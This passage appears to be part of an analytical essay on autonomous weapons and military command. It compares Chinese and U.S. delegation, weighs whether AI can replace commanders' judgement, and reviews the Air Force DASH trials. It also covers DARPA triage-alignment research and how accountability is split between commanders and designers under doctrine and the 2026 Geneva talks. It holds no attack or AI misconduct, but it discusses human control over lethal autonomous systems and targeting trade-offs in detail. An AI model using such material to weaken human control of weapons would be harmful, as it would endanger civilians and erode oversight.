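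This division is a judgement about how authority should move. Judging by the war in Afghanistan, a theatre commander might at first insist on approving each box, at least while the weapon is new and every strike attracts attention. That would be hard to keep up in a large war with heavy jamming.

### The same weapons in a centralised army

In the PLA, a company commander with the same munitions would serve alongside a political officer. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) describes the PLA as the Communist Party's armed wing, in which commissars share command with regular officers at every level. The contrast with the United States is partly one of aspiration, since Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* notes frequent concerns that American commanders also micromanage their subordinates.

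Some Chinese military researchers want more delegation as a way to cope with the volume of battlefield data and the demand for faster decisions, report Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the PLA to adopt delegation unevenly because it conflicts with Beijing's preference for political control. They describe three possible futures: full adoption, partial adoption and continued central control.

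Under partial adoption, senior commanders might accept delegation while mid-level officers continued to distrust their subordinates. The PLA could then make more use of "skip-echelon command", in which a senior headquarters bypasses the units in between, for example by sending an order from the theatre straight to a company, bypassing the brigade. Some units might perform well, but others could exceed their authority in a crisis. Even under full adoption, the PLA's dual command structure and its tendency to micromanage might leave front-line units with autonomy in name only.

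China's official position is that AI will not replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. Statements of the commander's authority therefore grew somewhat faster than coverage of AI. Lim stresses that a controlled newspaper is evidence of the institution's public position, not of what its officers believe.

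Lim cites research on Chinese procurement which concludes that China's leaders may use decision-support software to compensate for officers they distrust. Five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, in 2022 are no longer on it. Lim argues that the purges could undermine this use of the software by encouraging units to send false reports, which would corrupt its data. A tank classifier trained on images would be much less exposed to false reports than a system that ranks units by their reported readiness.

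*Technology vs Mission Command* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by two U.S. Army lieutenants, covers the same level of command as the running example. It argues that the PLA wants to use technology to make up for its infantry's lack of combat experience and initiative. In one training exercise, a Chinese squad used three armed or sensor-carrying "robot wolves", one for each fire team. The article recommends constant electronic warfare to deprive Chinese squads of this support, even if U.S. units often lose contact with their own headquarters as a result. An earlier article in the same journal, *The Limits of China’s NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026), finds that China's sergeants have become more professional but still work in a centralised culture that may cope badly when communications fail.

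Both articles forecast how the PLA would fight, drawing on manuals, training, personnel studies and other countries' wars. Tirk (2026) explains in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* that the PLA has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and that specialists disagree about whether it can overcome its organisational problems. Chinese command also varies because, according to the dissertation *China's Command Revolution*, leaders have adjusted the balance between political control and autonomy across domains and levels of warfare.

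Jamming would probably work best against drones that need a pilot and against units waiting for orders. It would have less effect on munitions that carry their own target-recognition software and can finish an attack without a communications link. Such weapons could suit a centralised army well, because headquarters can set their limits in advance and doesn't have to rely on a junior officer's judgment. They would be less effective if the situation changed and the officer on the spot had neither the authority to change the orders nor the habit of doing so.

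## Whether the judgement of commanders can be automated

An officer still sets the box, whatever the level of command. Some people, including Captain Hillman, expect software to take over that work too, while U.S. Army doctrine reserves it for people. One way to test the two views is to divide good judgement into parts and ask whether a machine needs each part to make tactical decisions well.

### What the art of command contains

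The classic account of commanders' judgement comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon and whose book *On War* was published posthumously in 1832. He thought that chance and poor information upset most plans, so good commanders need what he called genius, a combination of intellect and temperament suited to war. Genius includes coup d'oeil (French for "glance"), the ability to grasp a situation quickly from incomplete evidence, and the courage to act on that impression. Clausewitz doubted that any set of rules could replace genius. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, quote his remark that "talent and genius operate outside the rules".

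Armies now expect more of a commander than a quick eye and courage. At the bridge, the parts of the art might look like this:

| Part of the art | What the company commander does with it | Whether the munition needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid grasp of a situation | Realises that tanks leaving the road are heading for a ford | When the enemy does something the designers did not foresee |
| Weighing of purposes | Decides whether a tank is worth the danger to people near it | Yes, unless someone has weighed them beforehand |
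| Acceptance of risk | Attacks before all the reports are in | It needs a rule for uncertainty, but no courage |
| Moral restraint | Holds fire when a tank crew may be surrendering | Yes, wherever there are people |
| Leadership | Gets frightened soldiers to stay at the bridge | No, but the company does |

A machine can sometimes get the same result as a person without the human trait that produces it. An autopilot, for example, keeps an aircraft level without a sense of balance. Acceptance of risk is probably the easiest part of a commander's judgement to replace in this way, because soldiers need courage to overcome the fear of dying and a munition has no such fear. The commander or the designers still have to decide how much danger to accept on other people's behalf. They can write this down as a limit, though they may choose it badly.

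Moral restraint is more disputed. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that these weapons can make the use of force more ethical if engineers design them responsibly and experienced operators who know the law use them. A munition has no anger, so it will not shoot prisoners to avenge a friend, but it also has no reluctance to kill. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that anger is not the only danger, since colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence. People carried out that violence, so it is only indirect evidence about machines, but it does show that people who kill calmly do not always act with restraint.

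Leadership is the only part of command that munitions don't need at all. The hundred soldiers at the bridge may stay partly because their commander shares the danger. An army could automate every attack its munitions make and still need officers to lead its soldiers. The harder cases for automation are grasping a situation quickly and weighing purposes.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay, makes the most widely used argument about these two parts. It distinguishes working out what is the case from deciding what to do about it. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their scheme as four components of a decision: data about the situation, prediction (interpreting those data), judgement (choosing how to act in line with goals and values) and action. "Prediction" here covers the present as well as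 the future, so a classifier that labels a shape as a tank is making a prediction.

A little algebra shows how prediction and judgement fit together. Let p be the probability that an object is an enemy tank, B the benefit of destroying a tank and C the harm of hitting a civilian vehicle, measured on the same scale. An attack is expected to do more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

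Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a target is a tank. A commander who thinks the harm of a mistaken attack is twice the benefit of a correct one needs the probability to exceed 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and attacks. Another, who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit, needs it to exceed 0.9 and holds fire. They accept the same prediction but disagree about values, so training the classifier on more photographs of tanks would not settle which of them is right.

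Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction easy, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that people must combine with it. They therefore expect AI to make people more important in war. According to their abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), armies that adopt AI will tend to become more complex, and their enemies will attack the data and the judgement on which the software depends.

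The formula only partly supports this. If a better classifier raised p to 0.99, both commanders would attack, and their disagreement would no longer matter for that object. So better prediction settles some cases that used to need careful judgement. But it also lets an army find many more objects to attack, and each requires a judgement about whether attacking it would serve any purpose. The total amount of judgement an army needs could therefore rise or fall.

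The commander or the designer can fix the ratio of harm to benefit before the battle, as choosing a threshold already does, so the distinction also doesn't prove that people must make the judgement during the battle. It might even be possible to train a model to predict what a particular commander would decide, which would make judgement itself a kind of prediction.

### Boyd's loop and the case against an AI general

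John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist of war, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Armed forces often take this as advice to complete the cycle faster than the enemy, and they buy AI to do so. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that they have overlooked the orienting step.

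In Boyd's account, orientation is the picture of the world that a person brings to a situation, formed by inheritance, culture, earlier experience and what is happening now. It affects both what the person notices and what they decide. If the enemy column stopped 3 km short of the bridge, an officer who had fought this brigade before might suspect a feint and look for movement upstream. A munition's classifier would classify the stationary tanks the same way whether or not they were a decoy. If they were, observing, deciding and acting faster would only produce the wrong response sooner.

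Johnson adds that an enemy rarely keeps to the same rules for long, so data from earlier battles may mislead. People can then work from experience and rules of thumb, and reconsider how they are thinking. He concedes that their decisions are far from perfect and claims only that people have "a sporting chance". He also accepts that software helps with standardised work such as logistics and satellite navigation. His best-known example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe an automated warning of an American missile attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

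Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that machine learning cannot do the reasoning that command requires, in tactics or in strategy. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, as when a commander infers that a stopped column has probably run out of fuel because most columns that stopped there had. They argue that command in war requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a surprising fact, such as a column that has stopped with its engines running and its guns pointing the wrong way. More data and computing power would not help, in their view, because one kind of logic cannot stand in for the other. In a passage quoted by the Modern War Institute, they add that a commander also needs the judgement to know which kind of inference to use.

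Hunter and Bowen's argument from logic explains well why a tank classifier cannot replace a company commander, but it is less convincing as a claim about every future system. A current language model, asked why a column has stopped, can list possible explanations such as a fuel shortage, mines, a ford or a feint. Philosophers may dispute whether that is abduction (inference to the best explanation) or an imitation of it. An army would want to know how often the list includes the right explanation, and how often the model then picks it. Hunter and Bowen wrote about the machine learning of 2023, and their argument cannot establish these rates for later systems without tests.

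Those who think machines can match officers claim this only for tactical tasks with clear limits. The usual example in the early 2020s was a simulated dogfight in August 2020, in which an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot. In their notes, Hunter and Bowen credit Goldfarb and Lindsay with a good reason to doubt this evidence, which is that the system got used to complex opponents and was then fooled by a simpler one. Hunter and Bowen also cite a 2023 report of a person beating an AI system at the board game Go. A system with a good average score can therefore still have a weakness that an enemy would look for. Neither result shows that officers would do better overall, since enemies look for officers' weaknesses too.

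### What the Air Force's planning trials compared

The U.S. Air Force has directly compared software with officers in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of trials in Las Vegas that concern decision-support systems, not weapons. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first trial, in April 2025, where operators and software developers built prototypes together.

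| Trial | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy similar to that of human teams |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan operations that combine air, sea, space and electronic warfare | Best tool: 97% of plans viable, in under a minute. People: 48%, in about 19 minutes |
| MASH, May 2026 | Use several tools together, with Space Force personnel in the crew | Faster decisions, on a first look at the data |

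The Air Force's DASH 2 experiment pitted teams of people against teams assisted by software (TWZ, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software produced 30 times as many options. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 plans, so a program has to shortlist them.

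Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, put it at 16 times, while a general told Breaking Defense that the algorithms were about 400 times faster and that some of their plans would not work. The larger figure may reflect the number of plans as well as the time, since 16 × 30 is 480.

Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that six companies and an Air Force team brought tools to DASH 3, and that American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, protecting a drifting Navy ship and finding new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged. The Air Force then judged whether each proposed plan was viable and tactically valid.

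Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose unfamiliar problems on purpose and put the people under stress. Most of them knew about air operations but little about the other fields, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also worked on unclassified substitutes for their usual networks. The people and the AI tools all started from about 20 pages of briefing, which people under pressure forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand so that its software could use them.

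Another weakness of the published figures is that they compare the best tool with a typical human result. If six tools each produced 30 plans, and every plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, luck alone would usually lift the best score to nearly 90 per cent. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, so the best tool probably did outperform these people on these problems. But the best human crew may also have scored much higher than 48 per cent, and its score would be the fairer comparison.

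Even taken at face value, the result covers only a limited part of command. The briefing already contained the commander's intent and the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat its target. People had therefore supplied the purpose and much of the data, and the tools searched for ways to achieve that purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect software to do well at this kind of task. A viable plan also may not be worth carrying out.

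Generating plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for turning a problem into an order. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, with nobody checking in between, it would complete the whole process without error about 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). In practice, people would catch some errors between steps if they knew what a good plan looked like. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use and that they were meant to become components of a larger system.

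Later trials have added little to the comparison so far. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends from MASH resembled the previous successes but that analysis was continuing. Executive Gov's September 2026 report *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a crew under a Space Force officer and a government-owned program that lets rival companies' tools run side by side. The organisers measured the crew's workload, and one said that a well-designed human-machine team frees some of an operator's attention for other things.

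### Copying one person's values

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began In the Moment, a programme to build software for the part of a decision that DASH left to people. The software is meant to decide as trusted human experts would when those experts disagree about the right answer. The main test case is triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first.

Research on language models shows how a system's decisions can be matched to chosen attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) identified attributes that affect triage decisions, partly by interviewing experts. In each test, the model receives a situation, a question and several answers, which the researchers have labelled high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. The model succeeds if it picks the answer that fits the target the researchers set. *DecisionFlow* (2025) used six attributes,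 including fairness and attachment to protocol, each with a high and a low target, for a total of 12 targets.

If this worked for weapons, the company commander could give a munition a profile of his own attitude to risk instead of a threshold. The tests do not yet show that it would. They measure whether an answer matches a target, not whether patients live longer as a result. The researchers also wrote the possible answers, whereas a commander often has to think of an option nobody has listed. Most of the 2024 scenarios test one attribute at a time. At the bridge, reducing the risk that the tanks get across increases the risk to the refugees, and a single setting for risk aversion doesn't specify which risk the munition should avoid.

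Someone also has to choose the profile. A method that can make a model fairer can just as easily make it less fair, and "low fairness" is one of the 12 targets. Johnson raises similar doubts about a separate NATO project with Johns Hopkins University to build a digital triage assistant. He asks whether soldiers would follow it when the facts in front of them suggested otherwise, and whether badly hurt civilians would be treated after soldiers. A model matched to an officer can reproduce that officer's usual priorities, good or bad. It is harder to see how it would reproduce the officer's decision to set those priorities aside after looking at the road.

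### A wrong decision on a ridgeline in 2009

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions by describing one he got wrong. In August 2009 he led a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet.

Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He trusted them and authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

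He thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He also accepts that weapons may select their own targets at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But he would not let a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground, where the enemy hides among civilians, because he believes AI only computes and does not judge. A child crouching by a road may be playing, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which.

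His story is odd evidence for that conclusion, because his judgement failed in good conditions, with trained men, radio contact and air support. Someone who wanted to automate the decision could cite the same story. Yet a machine with the same reports would probably have attacked too, since every report pointed the same way. The firefight is better evidence about the information he had than about whether a person or a machine should weigh it.

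Agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it seems if the reports are not independent. Suppose each of three sources is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand times. But if the intercepts lead the snipers to expect an enemy, and the snipers' report leads the machine-gunners to see one too, the three may be wrong together nearly as often as one alone. Ramos doesn't say that this happened. If it did, software that treated the reports as independent would have put the probability of an enemy even higher than he did. Only another source, such as the exact positions of the other platoons, would have revealed a contradiction.

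A single case cannot show whether officers or machines make more mistakes. To compare them, researchers would have to give both the same recorded situations, including many in which the right decision is to hold fire, and count the errors of each kind. Petrov's refusal in 1983 proves that a person can catch a machine's error, and Ramos's firefight proves that a good officer can make an error, but neither case is evidence of how often this happens. Ramos also describes first-hand how convincing a mistake can look to the person making it, which is useful to anyone who designs training or software.

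### Whether officers would lose the skill

Ramos has had 17 years to learn from that decision. A platoon leader whose munitions choose the targets may never make one like it. Suppose a lieutenant now makes 200 decisions a year about engaging the enemy, 20 in each of ten exercises. If munitions take over nine in ten, the lieutenant is left with 20, which are likely to be the strange cases that the software could not handle. The lieutenant would then face the hardest decisions with a tenth of the practice.

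Johnson expects a similar loss of skill, but for a different reason. He argues that if generals use AI to direct small units from afar, young officers won't gain experience solving complicated tactical problems and will be unprepared when communications fail. He also thinks junior leaders will have more to judge than before, including how reliable an algorithm's predictions are and when someone should change its settings. He offers no data on how much skill they would lose, and good military evidence is hard to find.

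Aviation has more experience of this, because airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades. In a 2014 study in *Human Factors*, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

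Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and flying an airliner is much more orderly than a battle. The pattern is still worrying for armies, because the pilots kept the skills closest to drill, while the skills that suffered were closest to what Clausewitz meant by grasping a situation. An officer who supervises munitions might still handle the radio and the map well but lose the habit of working out what the enemy is doing. The study also suggests that freeing an operator's attention, which the DASH organisers count as a benefit, helps only if the operator uses it on the battle.

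The pilots also had a skill to retain, since they had learned to fly before they learned to supervise. A lieutenant who joins an army that already uses autonomous munitions may never acquire the equivalent skill. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her team a starting point. She could presumably see what was missing because she knew how to build a plan herself, and someone who had only received finished plans might not notice.

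The loss is not inevitable. Armies already teach judgement mainly through exercises, history and simulation, because most officers in peacetime have never made a decision in combat. Software could provide far more of this practice. Participants in DASH 2 faced 20 problems, and a school that taught with such problems could give a lieutenant hundreds in a year, with an explanation after each. Simulated decisions lack fear and real casualties, and they cover only situations that somebody thought to include, but an officer learns more from misjudging 50 simulated columns than from watching a munition handle them.

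The training would have to make officers do the thinking. They could write their own plan before seeing the software's, and run some exercises with the software switched off or with errors planted in its advice. This takes time, and armies buy planning software largely to save time. At the DASH 3 figures, a crew that wrote its own plan first would spend about 19 minutes on something the tool does in less than one. Spending that time on planning is what trains officers in an exercise, even though it would usually be a bad use of time in a battle. A commander under pressure to show how fast the unit has become will be tempted to cut it.

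## How doctrine divides responsibility between commanders and designers

U.S. Army doctrine makes commanders answer for what happens under their command, even when they are not at fault. If a driver crashes a truck while the company commander is asleep, the commander still has to explain what happened and put it right. This duty doesn't determine whether a court could punish anyone.

Newer official texts on military AI also assign duties to the people who build, buy and test it. But they tend to name commanders specifically and refer to everyone else collectively, as a state, a ministry or an "enterprise". Officers can therefore usually find out what they are responsible for, but not who is responsible for making their weapons reliable.

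### The revised targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the U.S. armed forces decide what to fire at. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders know about the April 2026 revision only from Bloomberg's June report, which NDTV carried.

In that account, a new chapter on the future of targeting says that AI will initiate actions under human monitoring and that future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Whatever automated tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

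Holding a commander responsible for the timing of an attack would become odd if software initiated it. A ship's captain accepts similar responsibility for the Phalanx gun, which fires automatically, but he decides when to switch on the automatic mode and usually knows what is coming. If a targeting system ran for weeks across a whole region, the commander might influence the timing of a given attack only by having left the system on.

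The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict a forecast about later systems. If the forecast came true, commanders would no longer make every decision themselves and would be in charge only in the sense that they could stop the system. The official also said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but someone still has to decide which decisions are critical.

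The doctrine tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, contains none. Commanders therefore must be careful but have no standard for how much checking is enough. The document suggests that AI could help corroborate a target by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public maps. Such checks might have flagged the school at Minab.

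### The accountability clause in Trump's memorandum

The "Accountability" paragraph in President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 (NSPM-11) covers civil liberties, privacy and related limits on agencies' use of AI, rather than who answers for AI in battle. It makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for ensuring that their organisations meet "these obligations" at every level of command. The same sentence requires accountability to keep pace with AI capabilities and with privacy and civil liberties regulations. The two preceding sentences set out the obligations. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and their use of AI must respect Americans' civil liberties and the laws that protect their privacy. Crowell & Moring also read the commanders' duty as one about privacy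 and civil liberties.

The memorandum's accountability clause therefore covers a commander whose staff use AI to search Americans' messages unlawfully. It doesn't mention a commander whose munitions hit a family's car abroad, so it adds nothing to the existing law and military doctrine that apply to that commander.

The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, uses broader wording than the memorandum. It promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command", which it describes as running from the American people through the president to the soldier. It later returns to "these obligations", shortly after a passage on censorship and surveillance. A fact sheet can summarise a presidential memorandum but can't extend it, so the broader wording is better evidence of what the administration wants to emphasise than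 of a new duty.

The memorandum covers designers under a different heading, "Assurance", which requires AI to be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside a system's intended operating conditions. Under this demanding standard, a tank classifier trained on summer photographs would have to work in snow. But the duty falls on the "national security enterprise" as a whole, which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. If the classifier failed in snow, the commander could not tell from the memorandum which official should have prevented the failure.

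Some of the supporting tasks are assigned to specific officials. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do and to submit standard testing methods for review by presidential advisers. A company commander could use the results of both, if the training covered the munitions in the launcher and not just AI in general.

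### British and NATO principles

Britain divides the work further. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI (2024), puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Under the principle on responsibility, the ministry must define who is responsible for each element of a system from development to disposal, even when the elements come from different suppliers. The ministry accepts that some of this responsibility may lie with the firms that build or integrate the system. It also tells the designated duty holder not to accept responsibility unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to the risks.

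Unlike the American texts, this last rule makes responsibility conditional. Suppose a vendor delivers the munitions without any figures on how often they mistake lorries for tanks. The British duty holder would have good grounds to send them back. An American commander could also decline to use them, but one who did use them would be responsible for the effects under the targeting doctrine, even without those figures. The British rule probably helps most well above company level, where an official has time to ask for more evidence. It would be little help to an officer who received the munitions an hour before the tanks were due at the bridge.

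NATO's six principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for "clear human responsibility" without specifying which human. Two of the principles, reliability and governability, are more useful for dividing duties. Reliability requires each system to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them throughout its life, which is work for buyers and testers. Governability requires people to be able to step in when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off, so designers have to provide the switch and an operator has to be able to reach it. Munitions that keep operating when their link is jammed would be hard to reconcile with governability, unless a preset time limit counts as a way of switching them off.

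### From the 2019 principles to the Geneva draft

States have worked on common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. Experts first met on the subject in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a formal expert group, which they have reconvened every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

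In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should consider this throughout a weapon's life. Another calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". This works for soldiers, but it is less clear how it applies to an engineer at a software company, who is outside the chain of command. A further principle makes risk assessment part of design and testing but leaves open who should do it.

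One summary by a chair of the expert group, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, was more specific about the user. It said states must ensure that "a human operator or commander" exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and on its use. The commander can set the box and the 40 minutes, but designers have to build a munition that stays within them.

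The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) sets out duties for almost every stage. States should review new weapons and later changes that significantly affect target selection. They should test weapons in realistic simulations and train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do. When using the weapons, they should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They must also have an effective way to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

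The draft says states "must" ensure individual accountability, but only "should" provide the understandable interfaces, guidance and training that would help individuals avoid mistakes. The difference probably reflects existing law, which already obliges states to suppress violations but doesn't prescribe how interfaces are designed. It matters for commanders because, read literally, the draft would let a state follow every "must" on accountability while giving its officers a confusing display, then discipline the officer who misread it. At least one clause does use "must" for design, requiring states to take the draft's prohibitions and other requirements into account when they design, develop and use a weapon.

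### What changed in September 2026

The group reached consensus on a non-binding final text early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version removed references to design and development, to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to ethical considerations.

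The cut to predictability and reliability affects the commander directly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the previous draft's requirements for testing and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. Its reasoning is sound, since a commander cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody has measured. The adopted text keeps the commander's responsibilities, because it still requires control and human judgement, but it includes less about the designers' responsibilities.

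The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the group's Dutch chair listing measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

The words "can understand" are also weaker than the wording of the December draft, which would have had states ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people actually understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. In another transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained the change by arguing that understanding is difficult to ensure. A state cannot guarantee that a captain has understood the test results, but it can guarantee that the captain received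 them and passed an exam on them. If a weapon merely has to be understandable, a state might meet the standard by writing a manual that commanders never receive.

The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The December version of the paragraph had been the clearest statement that the fault can lie in a weapon itself, before any commander uses it. Under that version, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not comply with the law of war, except small numbers for training and countermeasures.

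Commercial secrecy is a legitimate reason to favor the narrower text. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's position that nothing in the text should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, or should hamper legitimate research. A company commander has no use for source code but does need error rates, which a vendor can disclose without revealing how the classifier works.

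### Judgement before launch

The delegations also had to decide whether a commander's judgement counts if it comes before the weapon selects a target, a question the chair put to them directly, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Turkey answered that the text doesn't require constant direct control in every phase, and that a weapon may act within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, the order for the box would be a proper exercise of judgement. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

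Part of this dispute concerned a change in word order, from "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgment" in the final wording. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. If it applies only to judgement, someone could claim that software may exercise the control. Greece accepted the new order because, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

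The Red Cross proposed that states use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles, and never against people. This restriction would make judgement before launch easier. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target because of its use, but an hour later it may be carrying children. A tank stays a military object, so a target profile written months ago is less likely to be out of date. The company commander would not have had to predict how an object would be used, which nobody can do reliably. The restriction would not have protected a family in a car beside a tank. Earlier drafts contained it, but the July 2026 draft did not.

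### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties considered the expert group's report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

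About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under consensus rules, one objection would have been enough to block agreement. Until at least 2028, the division of responsibility between commanders and designers will therefore depend mainly on national doctrine, existing treaties and contracts. Countries that want a binding text will probably try to restore some of what was cut from the September text. Austria complained at that month's preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought in at the last minute.

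### Who has to do what, and when

These texts seldom name programme managers or developers, and usually place the duty on a state or a ministry. This table instead lists the people who would normally do the work.

| Stage | Actor | Duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Build displays that operators can understand | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
| Purchase | Programme managers | Settle who is responsible for each element, including suppliers' elements | British principles |
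| Testing | Testers | Test the system within well-defined uses | NATO principles |
| Weapon review | Military lawyers | Review the weapon, and later changes to how it selects targets | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
| Training | Armed services | Teach the weapon's capabilities and limits | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
| Planning | Commanders | Limit targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
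| Attack | Operators | Switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways | NATO principles |
| Attack | Commanders | Answer for priorities, effects and timing | U.S. targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg describes it |
| Afterwards | State investigators | Investigate possible violations | Geneva draft, December 2025 |

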